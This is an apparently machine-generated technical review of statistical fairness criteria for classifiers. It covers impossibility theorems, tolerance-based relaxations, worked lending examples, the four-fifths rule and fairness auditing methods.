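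Fixing the number of acceptances has a weaker effect. Suppose a lender must make exactly 500 loans to the 2,000 applicants. It can no longer refuse or accept everyone, but it can still hold a lottery that gives each applicant a 25 per cent chance. The lottery satisfies all three criteria, with an accuracy of 0.55.

If the lender may not randomise, it cannot use the lottery but can still refuse everyone. With one fixed threshold per group, the possible selection rates are 0, 0.30, 0.55 and 1 in group A, and 0, 0.22, 0.45 and 1 in group B. Even demographic parity alone can be met exactly only by lending to everyone or to no one. If the lender must also fill 500 places, there is no solution.

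An upper limit on the number selected cannot cause infeasibility by itself, because selecting no one satisfies it, but it can conflict with a required minimum. Suppose a clinic can treat at most a quarter of its patients and must treat at least half of the sick in each group. With the example's numbers, the clinic needs 520 places and has 500. This conflict does not come from requiring equality between groups, which is one reason to identify the responsible constraint before loosening a fairness tolerance.

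*Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies limits on how many people can be selected. It applies one threshold to all groups, partly because United States law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex. The method picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the largest gap in TPR. If that threshold would select too many people, the method raises it until the limit is met. The method always returns an answer because the TPR gap is only one term in the sum, but it does not guarantee equal TPRs. In more than 80 per cent of the configurations tested, the capacity limit alone determined the threshold, so the weight on the TPR gap made no difference.

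Requiring a minimum level of quality as well as parity can make a problem infeasible on real data. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) compares how well film recommendations serve women and men within each of six genres. Equally poor recommendations for both would satisfy parity, so the paper adds a quality target for each genre, set as a fraction of what the original ranking model achieved, and allows small deviations. With the target at 100 per cent, a solution existed on 6 of 10 random splits of the data. At 95 per cent it existed on 9, and at 90 per cent or less on all 10. The method can only mix 19 ranking rules fixed in advance, so a richer set of rules might have produced solutions on the splits that had none.

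### Predictive parity with equalized odds

Constant classifiers do not help with predictive parity. If a rule accepts everyone, or accepts people at random, each group's PPV equals its base rate, 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. If it rejects everyone, PPV is undefined.

PPV is tied to the error rates. Among the people selected in a group, the ratio of false to true positives is

(1−PPV)/PPV = (1−π)·FPR / (π·TPR),

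and solving for FPR gives the relation that Chouldechova published:

FPR = π/(1−π) · (1−PPV)/PPV · TPR.

The factor π/(1−π) is the base rate expressed as odds, which are 1 in A and 3/7 in B. If the groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, A's false positive rate must be 7/3 times B's, the ratio of their odds. In the example, the best rule that meets both conditions has a TPR of 0.5 in both groups and a false positive rate of 0.233 in A and 0.1 in B. Its PPV is 0.682 in both groups, and its accuracy is 0.707.

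If the groups instead share an operating point, the odds that a selected person is truly positive are always 7/3 times as high in A as in B, because moving the shared point changes both odds by the same factor. At (0.1, 0.5), the odds are 5 to 1 in A and 15 to 7 in B, which correspond to PPVs of 0.833 and 0.682.

In the COMPAS dispute, the false positive rate was about 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. By the relation, this ratio is the product of 1.6 from the difference in base rates, 1.4 from the higher TPR for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher PPV, which narrows the gap. Northpointe could have removed the TPR factor by choosing different thresholds, but the base-rate factor would have remained under exact predictive parity. The base-rate factor is also the least certain of the three, because Barenstein found errors in ProPublica's base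 rates.

The conflict has exceptions. Kim and colleagues restate Chouldechova's result and prove that if a classifier has equal PPVs, false positive rates and false negative rates, at least one of three conditions holds:

- The base rates are equal.
- The classifier has no false positives.
- The classifier has no true positives.

The second exception matters most in practice. If FPR is zero in both groups, everyone selected is a true positive, so PPV is 1 whatever the base rates are, even if the classifier misses many positives. A medical test that flagged 40 per cent of the sick in each group and nobody healthy would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. The common summary, that an imperfect classifier cannot meet both when base rates differ, is therefore slightly too strong. This exception does not apply to the score in the example, because even its top level contains 10 per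 cent of the negatives, so FPR is zero only when nobody is selected.

A classifier with no true positives selects either nobody or only people it should have rejected. Selecting nobody is a borderline case because PPV, which divides by the number of people selected, is then undefined. To avoid the fraction, Kim and colleagues write predictive parity as TP_A·FP_B = TP_B·FP_A, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Selecting nobody satisfies this version because both sides are zero, so a solver given the product form may return it as a valid solution.

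FOR parity conflicts with equalized odds in the same way. Among people not selected, the odds of a positive label are π/(1−π) · (1−TPR)/(1−FPR). If base rates differ, groups with the same TPR and FPR therefore have equal false omission rates only when TPR = 1 or FPR = 1. With different base rates, only the perfect classifier and the classifier that is always wrong satisfy predictive parity, FOR parity and equalized odds together.

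### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone has applied a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among the members of a group who receive a score of v, a fraction v have a positive label.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with negative labels have the same average score in both groups.
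- **Balance for the positive class:** people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible, meaning that people's recorded features determine their labels with certainty. A suitable score does exist in both cases. With equal base rates, for example, everyone can receive the base rate as their score.

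The result requires only mild assumptions. Each person has a set of features, and whoever assigns the scores knows what fraction of people with those features are positive. Among people with the same features, that fraction is the same in both groups. This is no real restriction, because the features may include the group itself. The scoring rule may randomly assign different scores to people with identical features. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so the result covers a judge's estimates as well as a computer's. Better training data would not remove the conflict unless the features became perfectly predictive.

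The proof needs little more than an average. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so π·y + (1−π)·x = π. Rearranged, this is

x = π/(1−π) · (1−y).

For group A, the equation is x = 1 − y, and for group B it is x = (3/7)(1 − y). The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups, and both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative then has a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1.

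Suppose the model in the example uses the share of positives at each level as its score, so that it is calibrated in both groups. People with positive labels then have an average score of 0.64 in A and 0.48 in B, and people with negative labels have an average score of 0.36 in A and 0.22 in B. Despite calibration, positive members of B score lower on average than positive members of A.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a yes-or-no classifier as a special case with two scores, one for the people selected and one for the rest. Calibration then requires both PPVs and FORs to be equal across groups, so their theorem has no exception for perfect precision. For example, a medical test that flags 40 per cent of the sick and nobody healthy has a PPV of 1 in both groups. But if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, the FOR, which is the share of sick people among those not flagged, is 0.375 in the first group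 and 0.205 in the second.

They add that demographic parity, meaning equal average scores, conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, and also with the two balance conditions together. The second claim has an exception, because giving everyone the same score satisfies demographic parity and both balance conditions. Such a score is the counterpart of the uninformative classifier.

### Testing compatibility with linear equations

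Kim and colleagues give a general test for whether criteria conflict. For two groups, they use eight counts: the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group. Four equations fix the number of positives and negatives in each group, and each linear criterion adds another. If no set of nonnegative counts satisfies all the equations, the criteria are incompatible.

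In the example, the three linear criteria add these equations:

- TP_A + FP_A = TP_B + FP_B (demographic parity, since the groups are the same size),
- TP_A/500 = TP_B/300 (equal opportunity),
- FP_A/500 = FP_B/700 (predictive equality).

The solutions are TP_A = FP_A = 5k, TP_B = 3k and FP_B = 7k, for any k from 0 to 100. The criteria pass the compatibility test because solutions exist, although all of them are uninformative. A developer who relies on the test should also compute the best accuracy among the solutions. Adding predictive parity in its product form gives 35k² = 15k², so k must be 0 and the only remaining solution is to refuse everyone.

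The same equations refine the theorem about scores. Suppose a calibrated classifier has two scores, v₀ < v₁. Kim and colleagues show that the base rates and the two scores then determine all eight counts. The selection rate in each group must be (π−v₀)/(v₁−v₀), so a solution exists only if both base rates lie between v₀ and v₁. If the base rates differ, demographic parity is impossible. Equal opportunity then requires v₀ = 0, which means that the classifier misses no positives, and predictive equality requires v₁ = 1, which means that it selects no negatives.

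### Which combinations are possible

Most of these results show which criteria cannot be satisfied together, but Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, aim to list the combinations that can. They consider the five criteria used so far, along with overall accuracy equality, which requires equal accuracy across groups, and treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives across groups.

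A combination of criteria is called possible if every entry in both groups' outcome tables can still vary over some range when the criteria are imposed. This must hold for a whole region of base-rate pairs, so a combination that works only when the base rates are equal does not count. By this definition, all 21 pairs of the seven criteria are possible, as are 5 of the 35 sets of three, but no set of four is. A possible combination is maximal if adding any other criterion makes it impossible. The twelve maximal combinations are the five sets of three and seven of the pairs.

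Simple algebra shows what each of the five sets of three requires when base rates differ, and the last column gives the best result in the example:

| Exact criteria | What they require | Best accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality | TPR = FPR | 0.60 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive equality, equal accuracy | TPR = 1 − FPR | 0.74 |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Any two imply the third | 0.707 |
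| Predictive equality, FOR parity, treatment equality | Any two imply the third | 0.70 |
| Predictive parity, FOR parity, equal accuracy | PPV = 1 − FOR | No solution |

In the second row, one of the most accurate equalized-odds rules, which puts both groups at (0.26, 0.74), also gives them the same accuracy. Adding the third criterion therefore does not reduce accuracy in this example.

Four of the seven maximal pairs combine demographic parity with predictive parity, FOR parity, equal accuracy or treatment equality. The other three are equal opportunity with FOR parity, predictive equality with predictive parity, and equal accuracy with treatment equality. In their preprint, Defrance and De Bie (2023) use "predictive equality" differently, to mean FOR parity.

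Demographic parity appears in only one set of three, and a short identity explains one of the failures. A group's base rate is the average of its PPV and its FOR, weighted by the shares of people selected and not selected:

π = s·PPV + (1−s)·FOR.

If two groups have the same selection rate, positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR), they must have the same base rate. Demographic parity, predictive parity and FOR parity therefore have no joint solution when base rates differ, even for a perfect classifier.

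The definition of "possible" gives odd results in extreme cases. Demographic parity and equalized odds count as jointly possible because a lottery satisfies both and its chance of selecting someone can vary freely. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge that such a classifier is essentially random, and that earlier work by Solon Barocas and others counted the two criteria as incompatible for that reason. A classifier with no false positives satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds, and a developer would much prefer it to a lottery, but that combination counts as impossible because the number of false positives cannot vary.

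Criteria that can be met together can still produce undesirable differences in accuracy between groups. Predictive equality with predictive parity might appeal to defendants, since both limit false positives. When base rates differ and there are some false positives, this pair makes each group's accuracy proportional to its share of negatives. In the example, the best such rule has an accuracy of 0.557 in A and 0.78 in B. Defrance and De Bie examine the pair with COMPAS base rates of 0.54 for Black defendants and 0.43 for white defendants, and consider the difference in accuracy large enough to be undesirable. At those base rates, accuracy for Black defendants would be about 81 per cent of that for white defendants.

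The combination in the last row of the table has no solution in the example, even though the catalogue lists it as possible. With PPV = 1 − FOR, the identity for the base rate means that B's PPV must be at least 0.7. But the highest PPV achievable in B with this score is 0.682, the share of positives at its top level. The catalogue covers every conceivable table of outcomes, whereas post-processing can reach only those inside each group's ROC hull. Kim and colleagues therefore also describe a version of their method for a particular trained classifier, in which each group is restricted to the operating points that post-processing can reach.

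## How much disparity must be tolerated before the criteria become compatible?

With a tolerance of zero, demographic parity and equalized odds together permit only uninformative classifiers. A small tolerance permits slightly informative ones, and a little algebra shows how informative they can be. The gap in selection rates between A and B splits into three parts:

s_A − s_B = (π_A − π_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B) + π_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1−π_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B).

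If the groups share an operating point, the last two parts vanish and the equation for the exact case remains. Now let the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR be as large as δ_DP, δ_TPR and δ_FPR. Rearranging gives

TPR_B − FPR_B ≤ [δ_DP + π_A·δ_TPR + (1−π_A)·δ_FPR] / (π_A − π_B).

The left side measures how informative the classifier is in group B. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for a perfect classifier. The same limit holds for group A, with π_B in place of π_A in the numerator. If all three tolerances equal δ, both limits become 2δ/(π_A − π_B), which is 10δ in the example.

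| Tolerance on all three | Limit on TPR − FPR | Best accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.633 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.666 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.732 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.737 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.742 |

Up to a tolerance of 0.04, the best rule reaches the limit in both groups, and each extra 0.01 of tolerance raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Above that, the score itself is the main limit on accuracy, and raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only half a percentage point.

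Meeting the limit is necessary but does not guarantee a solution. At a tolerance of 0.10 the limit no longer excludes anything, but a perfect classifier would still fail because its selection rates differ by 0.20.

The demographic-parity tolerance has a weight of 1 in the numerator, and the weights of the other two tolerances add up to 1, so loosening demographic parity by 0.01 raises the limit as much as loosening both of the others by 0.01. The base-rate gap in the denominator matters just as much. If base rates differ by 0.001, as they might by chance, a tolerance of 0.0005 removes the limit. The collapse that Kim and colleagues saw in randomly assigned groups results from demanding exact equality.

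*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers would repay on time, but only a tenth of the young ones. If the classifier has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups, the bank preselects 43 per cent of the experienced workers and 34 per cent of the young ones. Keeping the error rates equal therefore requires a demographic-parity tolerance of at least 0.093. If the same tolerance applies to demographic parity, equal TPR and equal FPR, it must be at least about 0.047 for a classifier this informative to be possible.

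### Adding predictive parity and FOR parity

The identity π = s·PPV + (1−s)·FOR holds in each group. Subtracting B's version from A's and regrouping gives

π_A − π_B = (s_A − s_B)(PPV_B − FOR_B) + s_A(PPV_A − PPV_B) + (1−s_A)(FOR_A − FOR_B).

The left side is a fact about the population, which no decision rule can change. Whatever the rule, the three terms on the right have to add up to it, so closing one gap widens another. In the example they add up to 0.20:

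| Rule | From selection rates | From PPV | From FOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality within 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.056 | 0.121 |

The unconstrained classifier nearly satisfies both predictive criteria because its selection rates differ so much between groups. Once the rule brings those rates within 0.05 of each other, most of the base-rate gap becomes a difference in false omission rate (FOR).

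If demographic parity, predictive parity and FOR parity all hold within δ, the first term is at most δ, because PPV_B − FOR_B cannot exceed 1. The other two terms add up to a weighted average of two gaps that are each at most δ, so their sum is also at most δ. The base-rate gap can therefore be at most 2δ. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 allows a base-rate gap of at most 0.10, but the actual gap is 0.20, so no classifier, even a perfect one, can meet all the criteria. The base rates in ProPublica's COMPAS data differ by 0.12, so the tolerance would have to be at least 0.06.

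With unequal tolerances, the base-rate gap can be at most δ_DP plus the larger of δ_PPV and δ_FOR. For a gap of up to 0.20, a developer could satisfy this limit with a tolerance of 0.05 for demographic parity and 0.15 for the other two criteria.

Real scores need a tolerance above the minimum, because PPV_B − FOR_B is 1 only for perfect prediction. The example's score cannot raise this difference above 0.49, so the common tolerance must be at least 0.20/1.49, or about 0.134. This calculation leaves out equalized odds, which could raise the required tolerance but not lower it.

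### Selecting almost nobody, or almost everybody

One way to pass most of the tests is to make very few positive decisions. Suppose the classifier selects 22 people from each group of 1,000, and 15 of the 22 are true positives in both groups. Selection rates and PPV are then equal, and TPR and FPR are so close to zero that they can differ only slightly between groups. The opposite approach is to refuse very few people, such as 45 from each group, of whom 10 have a positive label in both. The example's score can produce either rule.

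| Rate | 22 selected: A | 22 selected: B | Gap | 45 refused: A | 45 refused: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0 |
| TPR | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.013 |
| FPR | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.020 |
| PPV | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0 | 0.513 | 0.304 | 0.209 |
| FOR | 0.496 | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 |

If two groups have the same selection rate s and the same PPV, the gap in FOR is (π_A − π_B)/(1−s). If they have the same selection rate and the same FOR, the gap in PPV is (π_A − π_B)/s. When only a few people are selected, the gap in FOR is close to the base-rate gap of 0.20, because the people refused are nearly the whole group and their share of positives is close to the base rate. When almost everybody is selected, the gap in PPV is close to 0.20 because the people selected are nearly the whole group.

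The rule that selects 22 people has an accuracy of 0.608, barely better than refusing everyone, and the other has an accuracy of 0.425. A lender with a very small budget may have to select this few people anyway, and so gives up little by meeting four of the five criteria. The remaining disparity is among the people refused, of whom half in A would have repaid, compared with 29 per cent in B.

### The approximate theorem for scores

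Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose calibration and the two balance conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of people with positive labels is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

As ε shrinks, f(ε) also shrinks, and the data must come close to either equal base rates or perfect prediction. The proof follows the one for the exact case, with each equation loosened. If the base rates are far apart, the loosened equations leave very little score for people with negative labels.

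Because of the square root, the theorem is weak at tolerances that developers might choose. At ε = 0.05, f(ε) is 0.32, so the example's base-rate gap of 0.20 satisfies the conclusion and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem constrains the example only when ε is below about 0.026.

The reason is that the theorem covers every pair of base rates, and calibration that is itself only approximate. A direct calculation for the example, with exact calibration, gives a much stricter answer. As before, calibration ties the average score of the negatives, x, to that of the positives, y, with x = 1 − y in A and x = (3/7)(1 − y) in B. If x and y may each differ by 0.05 between the groups, then

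(1 − y_B) − 0.05 ≤ 1 − y_A = x_A ≤ x_B + 0.05 = (3/7)(1 − y_B) + 0.05,

and so 1 − y_B is at most 0.175. Positives in B must have an average score of at least 0.825, and by the same equations positives in A need at least 0.875. The example's calibrated score gives them 0.48 and 0.64. A tolerance of 0.05 does make a calibrated and balanced score possible in principle, but only with far better predictions.

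### How many classifiers satisfy relaxed criteria?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than people assume, because practitioners usually accept approximate equality. They study equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates (the same as equal opportunity, since the false negative rate is 1 − TPR) and predictive parity. They do not study demographic parity or FOR parity, so neither of the limits derived above applies to their results.

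A solver listed the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) for two groups, in steps of 0.01, that are consistent with the groups' base rates and keep the gap between the groups on each metric within a margin. Across all pairs of base rates from 0.01 to 0.99, a margin of zero left 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates, and a margin of 0.1 left 199,314. At a margin of 0.05, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 0.2, and the most when both were near 0.5. There were also more at high PPV than at low.

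Even when many solutions exist, they may not include the ones a developer wants. Bell and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler set of criteria, with equal accuracy in place of predictive parity. The share of all possible (FPR, false negative rate) pairs that remain feasible is 4δ/g − 4δ²/g², where g is the base-rate gap and δ the margin. For δ = 0.05 and g = 0.2 this is 75 per cent. A classifier meets their condition if its false positive and false negative rates are within 2δ/g of each other, as a perfect classifier's are. With demographic parity as the third criterion, the limit derived earlier also leaves 75 per cent of the pairs feasible, but it rules out the best classifiers, including every one whose TPR exceeds its FPR by more than 0.5.

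The second part of the study used real data: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and US census records. These gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, with base-rate gaps from 0.34 to 45.28 percentage points. For each combination and a range of list lengths, an optimiser searched for a list of people to select. It maximised PPV up to a cap of 70 per cent, so that solutions could not depend on perfect prediction.

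The margins here were ratios. Each group's FPR, false negative rate and PPV had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group. For large rates, this allows more disparity than an absolute margin of 0.05. With a reference PPV of 0.70, for example, any PPV from 0.56 to 0.84 would pass.

Of the 32 combinations, 3 had no solution at any length and 15 had a solution at every length. The table shows the three with no solution and four of the others.

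| Task and groups | Lowest and highest base rate (%) | Gap (points) | List lengths with a solution (% of people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam, by sex | 30.9, 31.3 | 0.3 | All |
| US income, by sex | 35.8, 47.1 | 11.4 | All |
| US travel time, by race | 48.5, 69.2 | 20.6 | 5 to 55 |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 44.8, 90.1 | 45.3 | 5 to 10 |
| Ukrainian-language exam, by sex | 4.3, 10.7 | 6.4 | None |
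| Loan default, by education | 10.5, 25.4 | 14.9 | None |
| German exam, rural or urban | 8.6, 27.0 | 18.4 | None |

The length of the list relative to the number of positives probably explains this pattern. The size of the gap does not explain it by itself, since a gap of 6.4 points failed and one of 45.3 passed. In the diabetes data, 62 per cent of people are positive, so a list of 5 per cent misses nearly all of them in both groups, and the false negative rates are automatically similar. In the Ukrainian-language exam, only 7 per cent are positive, so a list of 5 per cent that is 70 per cent correct contains nearly half of them, and the false negative rates can differ. Bell and colleagues find it counter-intuitive that tight limits on the number selected make fair lists easier to find, but such limits are a milder form of selecting almost nobody.

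More groups make the problem harder. Bell and colleagues show that splitting people by two attributes at once can never reduce the largest base-rate gap. For US income, the gap is 11.4 points by sex, 19.6 by race, and 29.6 by race and sex together. The longest list with a solution includes everyone when groups are defined by sex, 50 per cent of people when defined by race, and 35 per cent when defined by both. By the limit derived above, adding demographic parity and FOR parity for the combined groups would require a tolerance of at least 0.148.

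The optimiser chose people by looking at their true labels. Bell and colleagues justify this by noting that if a suitable list of people exists, so does a model that produces it, even if that model only looks up each person's index. Jiang and Dobriban reply that this assumes a classifier can produce any assignment of labels to the test set, and that it requires tuning features of the population that developers do not normally control.

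The objection is strong for anyone doing post-processing. With the example's score, no list from B can be more than 68.2 per cent correct, however short it is, but the optimiser could make B's list 70 per cent correct by choosing enough actual positives.

Still, the original theorems also cover every conceivable classifier, so Bell and colleagues' test is a fair answer to them. It shows that, for these three criteria, base rates alone seldom rule out a solution. If a search that sees the true labels finds no list of a given precision, no score will find one either, but a solution found by such a search may be out of reach for a real classifier. The failures also depend on the precision chosen. With a cap of 85 per cent instead of 70, the German exam had solutions for lists of 5 to 10 per cent. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a suitable model once one is known to exist.

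### Where tolerances come from

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the margin in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and subject experts. They mention 2, 5 and 10 per cent as margins that might be satisfactory, though there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these numbers.

The best-known official threshold is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a tolerance on demographic parity, expressed as a ratio.

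Two classifiers can rank differently on fairness depending on whether disparity is measured as a ratio or a difference. In the example, two equalized-odds rules both have an accuracy of 0.74. When both groups have a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.5, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.22, a gap of 0.08 and a ratio of 0.73. When those error rates are 0.3 and 0.8, the selection rates are 0.55 and 0.45, a gap of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.82. Only the second rule passes the four-fifths test, although its gap is larger. Exact equalized odds can therefore be combined with the four-fifths rule here without losing accuracy, whereas combining it with a demographic-parity tolerance of 0.05 would lower accuracy.

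The four-fifths rule is stricter than a tolerance of 0.05 when the higher selection rate is below 0.25, and looser above that. Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments because differences are too lenient when rates are small. False positive rates of 0.002 and 0.04 are within 0.05 of each other, although one is twenty times the other. The same problem arises with the rule that selects 22 people from each group. Its true positive rates, 0.03 and 0.05, pass at a tolerance of 0.05, but a positive member of A is only 60 per cent as likely to be selected as a positive member of B.

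SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review quoted the agency's earlier description of the plan, which said the change would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that employers remain liable under Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, for practices with a disparate impact. Employers can therefore still face claims over unequal selection rates, but with less official guidance on how large a difference is acceptable.

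Dutch practice relies on demographic parity without a comparable numerical threshold. Bargh and colleagues describe an investigation of student grants that checked whether each group's share of the selected students matched its share of the population, and they prove that this test is equivalent to demographic parity. The assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for the same comparison when profiling selects people for closer investigation.

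Auditors like demographic parity because testing for it requires no true labels. But without true labels they do not know the base rates, so they cannot calculate how much disparity in error rates a given tolerance implies. Bargh and colleagues urge them to examine the base rates before relying on demographic parity.

### Auditing against a tolerance

Once somebody has set a tolerance, an auditor has to judge from a sample whether a classifier exceeds it. Many statistical tests check whether the gap is exactly zero, and with enough data they flag gaps that nobody considers serious. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a group's disparity from a reference value, such as the overall selection rate, is larger than a preset amount. The auditor must say beforehand which direction of disparity counts as harmful.

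An auditor who wants to certify a violation needs a test that rarely makes false accusations. The certification test has a 5 per cent chance of falsely declaring a violation when the true disparity is exactly at the tolerance. When the true disparity is smaller, that chance falls towards zero as the sample grows. The test also gives a lower confidence bound on the disparity. If the bound is above the tolerance, the auditor can certify a violation. If it is above zero but below the tolerance, the data show a disparity but do not show that it exceeds the tolerance.

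For auditors who want early warnings, even with some false alarms, Tang and colleagues propose screening tests that are more sensitive near the tolerance. With the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive test has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when the disparity is well inside the tolerance and, by their formula, 12.6 per cent when it is exactly at the tolerance.

Post-processing usually puts a classifier at the edge of at least one tolerance, because the most accurate rule tends to be there. The three-criterion rule in the example has selection rates of 0.30 and 0.25, a gap exactly equal to the 0.05 tolerance. In a fresh sample of 1,000 people per group, the standard error of that gap is about 0.02, so the measured gap would exceed 0.05 about half the time. By a normal approximation, an auditor would need to measure a gap of about 0.083 to certify a violation at the 5 per cent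 level. With 100 people per group, the figure is about 0.15, three times the tolerance. A developer who wants to pass a simple check of the measured gap has to aim well inside the tolerance, which reduces accuracy by the first limit above.

When auditors examine many groups at once, some will appear to be treated unfairly by chance. Tang and colleagues combine their certification test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, to limit the expected share of flags that are false. Their guarantee requires groups that do not overlap, so it covers the combinations of race and sex, for instance, but not an audit that tests women as one group and Black people as another.

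## How do methods handle predictive parity, which is a ratio?

In the example, the most accurate rule that keeps the gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality within 0.05 leaves a gap of 0.19 in positive predictive value (PPV). A limit on that gap does not fit into the linear program because PPV is a fraction whose denominator, the selection rate, depends on the program's variables.

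Linear criteria have a convenient property. If two rules each keep the gap in selection rates within 0.05, so does a rule that applies one of them to a random half of the people and the other to the rest, because its gap is the average of the two. PPV behaves differently. The first two rules in this table satisfy predictive parity exactly, and the mixture of them misses it by 0.149:

| Rule | Selected in A (positives) | PPV in A | Selected in B (positives) | PPV in B |
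|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few from A, many from B | 22 (15) | 0.682 | 220 (150) | 0.682 |
| Everyone from A, few from B | 1,000 (500) | 0.500 | 42 (21) | 0.500 |
| Each rule for a random half | 511 (257.5) | 0.504 | 131 (85.5) | 0.653 |

In the mixture, nearly everyone selected from A comes from the rule with a PPV of 0.5, and most of those selected from B come from the rule with a PPV of 0.682. The rules that satisfy predictive parity therefore form a non-convex set, meaning that a point between two permitted rules may be forbidden. The algebra has the same problem. With S for the number of people selected in a group and TP for the number of true positives among them, a limit of δ on the PPV gap becomes

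TP_A·S_B − TP_B·S_A ≤ δ·S_A·S_B,

together with the same inequality with A and B exchanged. Every term is a product of two unknowns. A solver that improves a rule step by step can then stop at one that beats its neighbours but is far from the best.

### Predictive parity on its own

When predictive parity is the only criterion, the best rule is often simple. In the example, group B keeps its threshold, and group A also accepts about 12 per cent of the people at its bottom score level, which lowers A's PPV to B's 0.682. This achieves exact predictive parity and lowers accuracy only from 0.765 to 0.750.

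*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) proves that every optimal rule uses a separate threshold for each group if the lowest group PPV under the unconstrained classifier is at least as high as the highest group base rate. Any randomisation then happens only at the threshold. The example meets this condition, since its lowest PPV is 0.682 and its highest base rate is 0.5. The condition also holds whenever no group's base rate exceeds the unconstrained threshold, which is common when false positives are penalised heavily or few places are available.

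FairBayes-DPP first estimates each person's probability of a positive label and checks the condition on the data. If the condition fails, it returns a recommendation to use a different fairness criterion. Otherwise, it tries many thresholds for one group and, for each, finds the thresholds that give the other groups the same PPV. This search is quick because raising a threshold never lowers a group's PPV. The algorithm keeps the combination with the lowest weighted error.

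Threshold rules can be a poor choice for predictive parity. Suppose a small group C, with a base rate of 0.8, replaces A. Every threshold rule in C has a PPV of at least 0.8, but the example's score cannot give B a PPV above 0.682, so no pair of threshold rules that selects people from both groups satisfies predictive parity. A rule for C can still match B's 0.682 by rejecting some of C's strongest applicants and accepting weaker ones. Zeng and colleagues proved that no threshold rule is optimal when the majority group is large enough and the condition fails in this way. They describe the result as unfairness within the minority group.

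FairBayes-DPP searches along a single threshold and leaves the other criteria free. Combining predictive parity with them takes a more general method.

### Bounds on each group's value

A comparison between two PPVs is non-convex, but a comparison between one PPV and a fixed number is linear. The requirement that a group's PPV be at least 0.6 is the same as

π·TPR ≥ 0.6·[π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR],

and the unknowns are no longer multiplied together. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, built a general method on this step. They replace the comparison between groups with a lower and an upper bound that every group must respect, and they try many pairs of bounds.

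For a tolerance of 0.05 and a step of 0.01, the intervals for PPV run from 0 to 0.06, from 0.01 to 0.07, and so on up to 1, for a total of 95. If a rule's PPV gap is at most 0.05, its group PPVs all fall inside at least one interval. The method finds the most accurate rule for each interval and returns the most accurate of these. Since the intervals are 0.06 wide, the PPV gap can exceed the tolerance by up to 0.01.

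The main version of the method uses ratios, for example by requiring the lowest group's value to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The intervals then widen as the values rise. With a step of 0.05, one interval runs from 0.60 to 0.8125.

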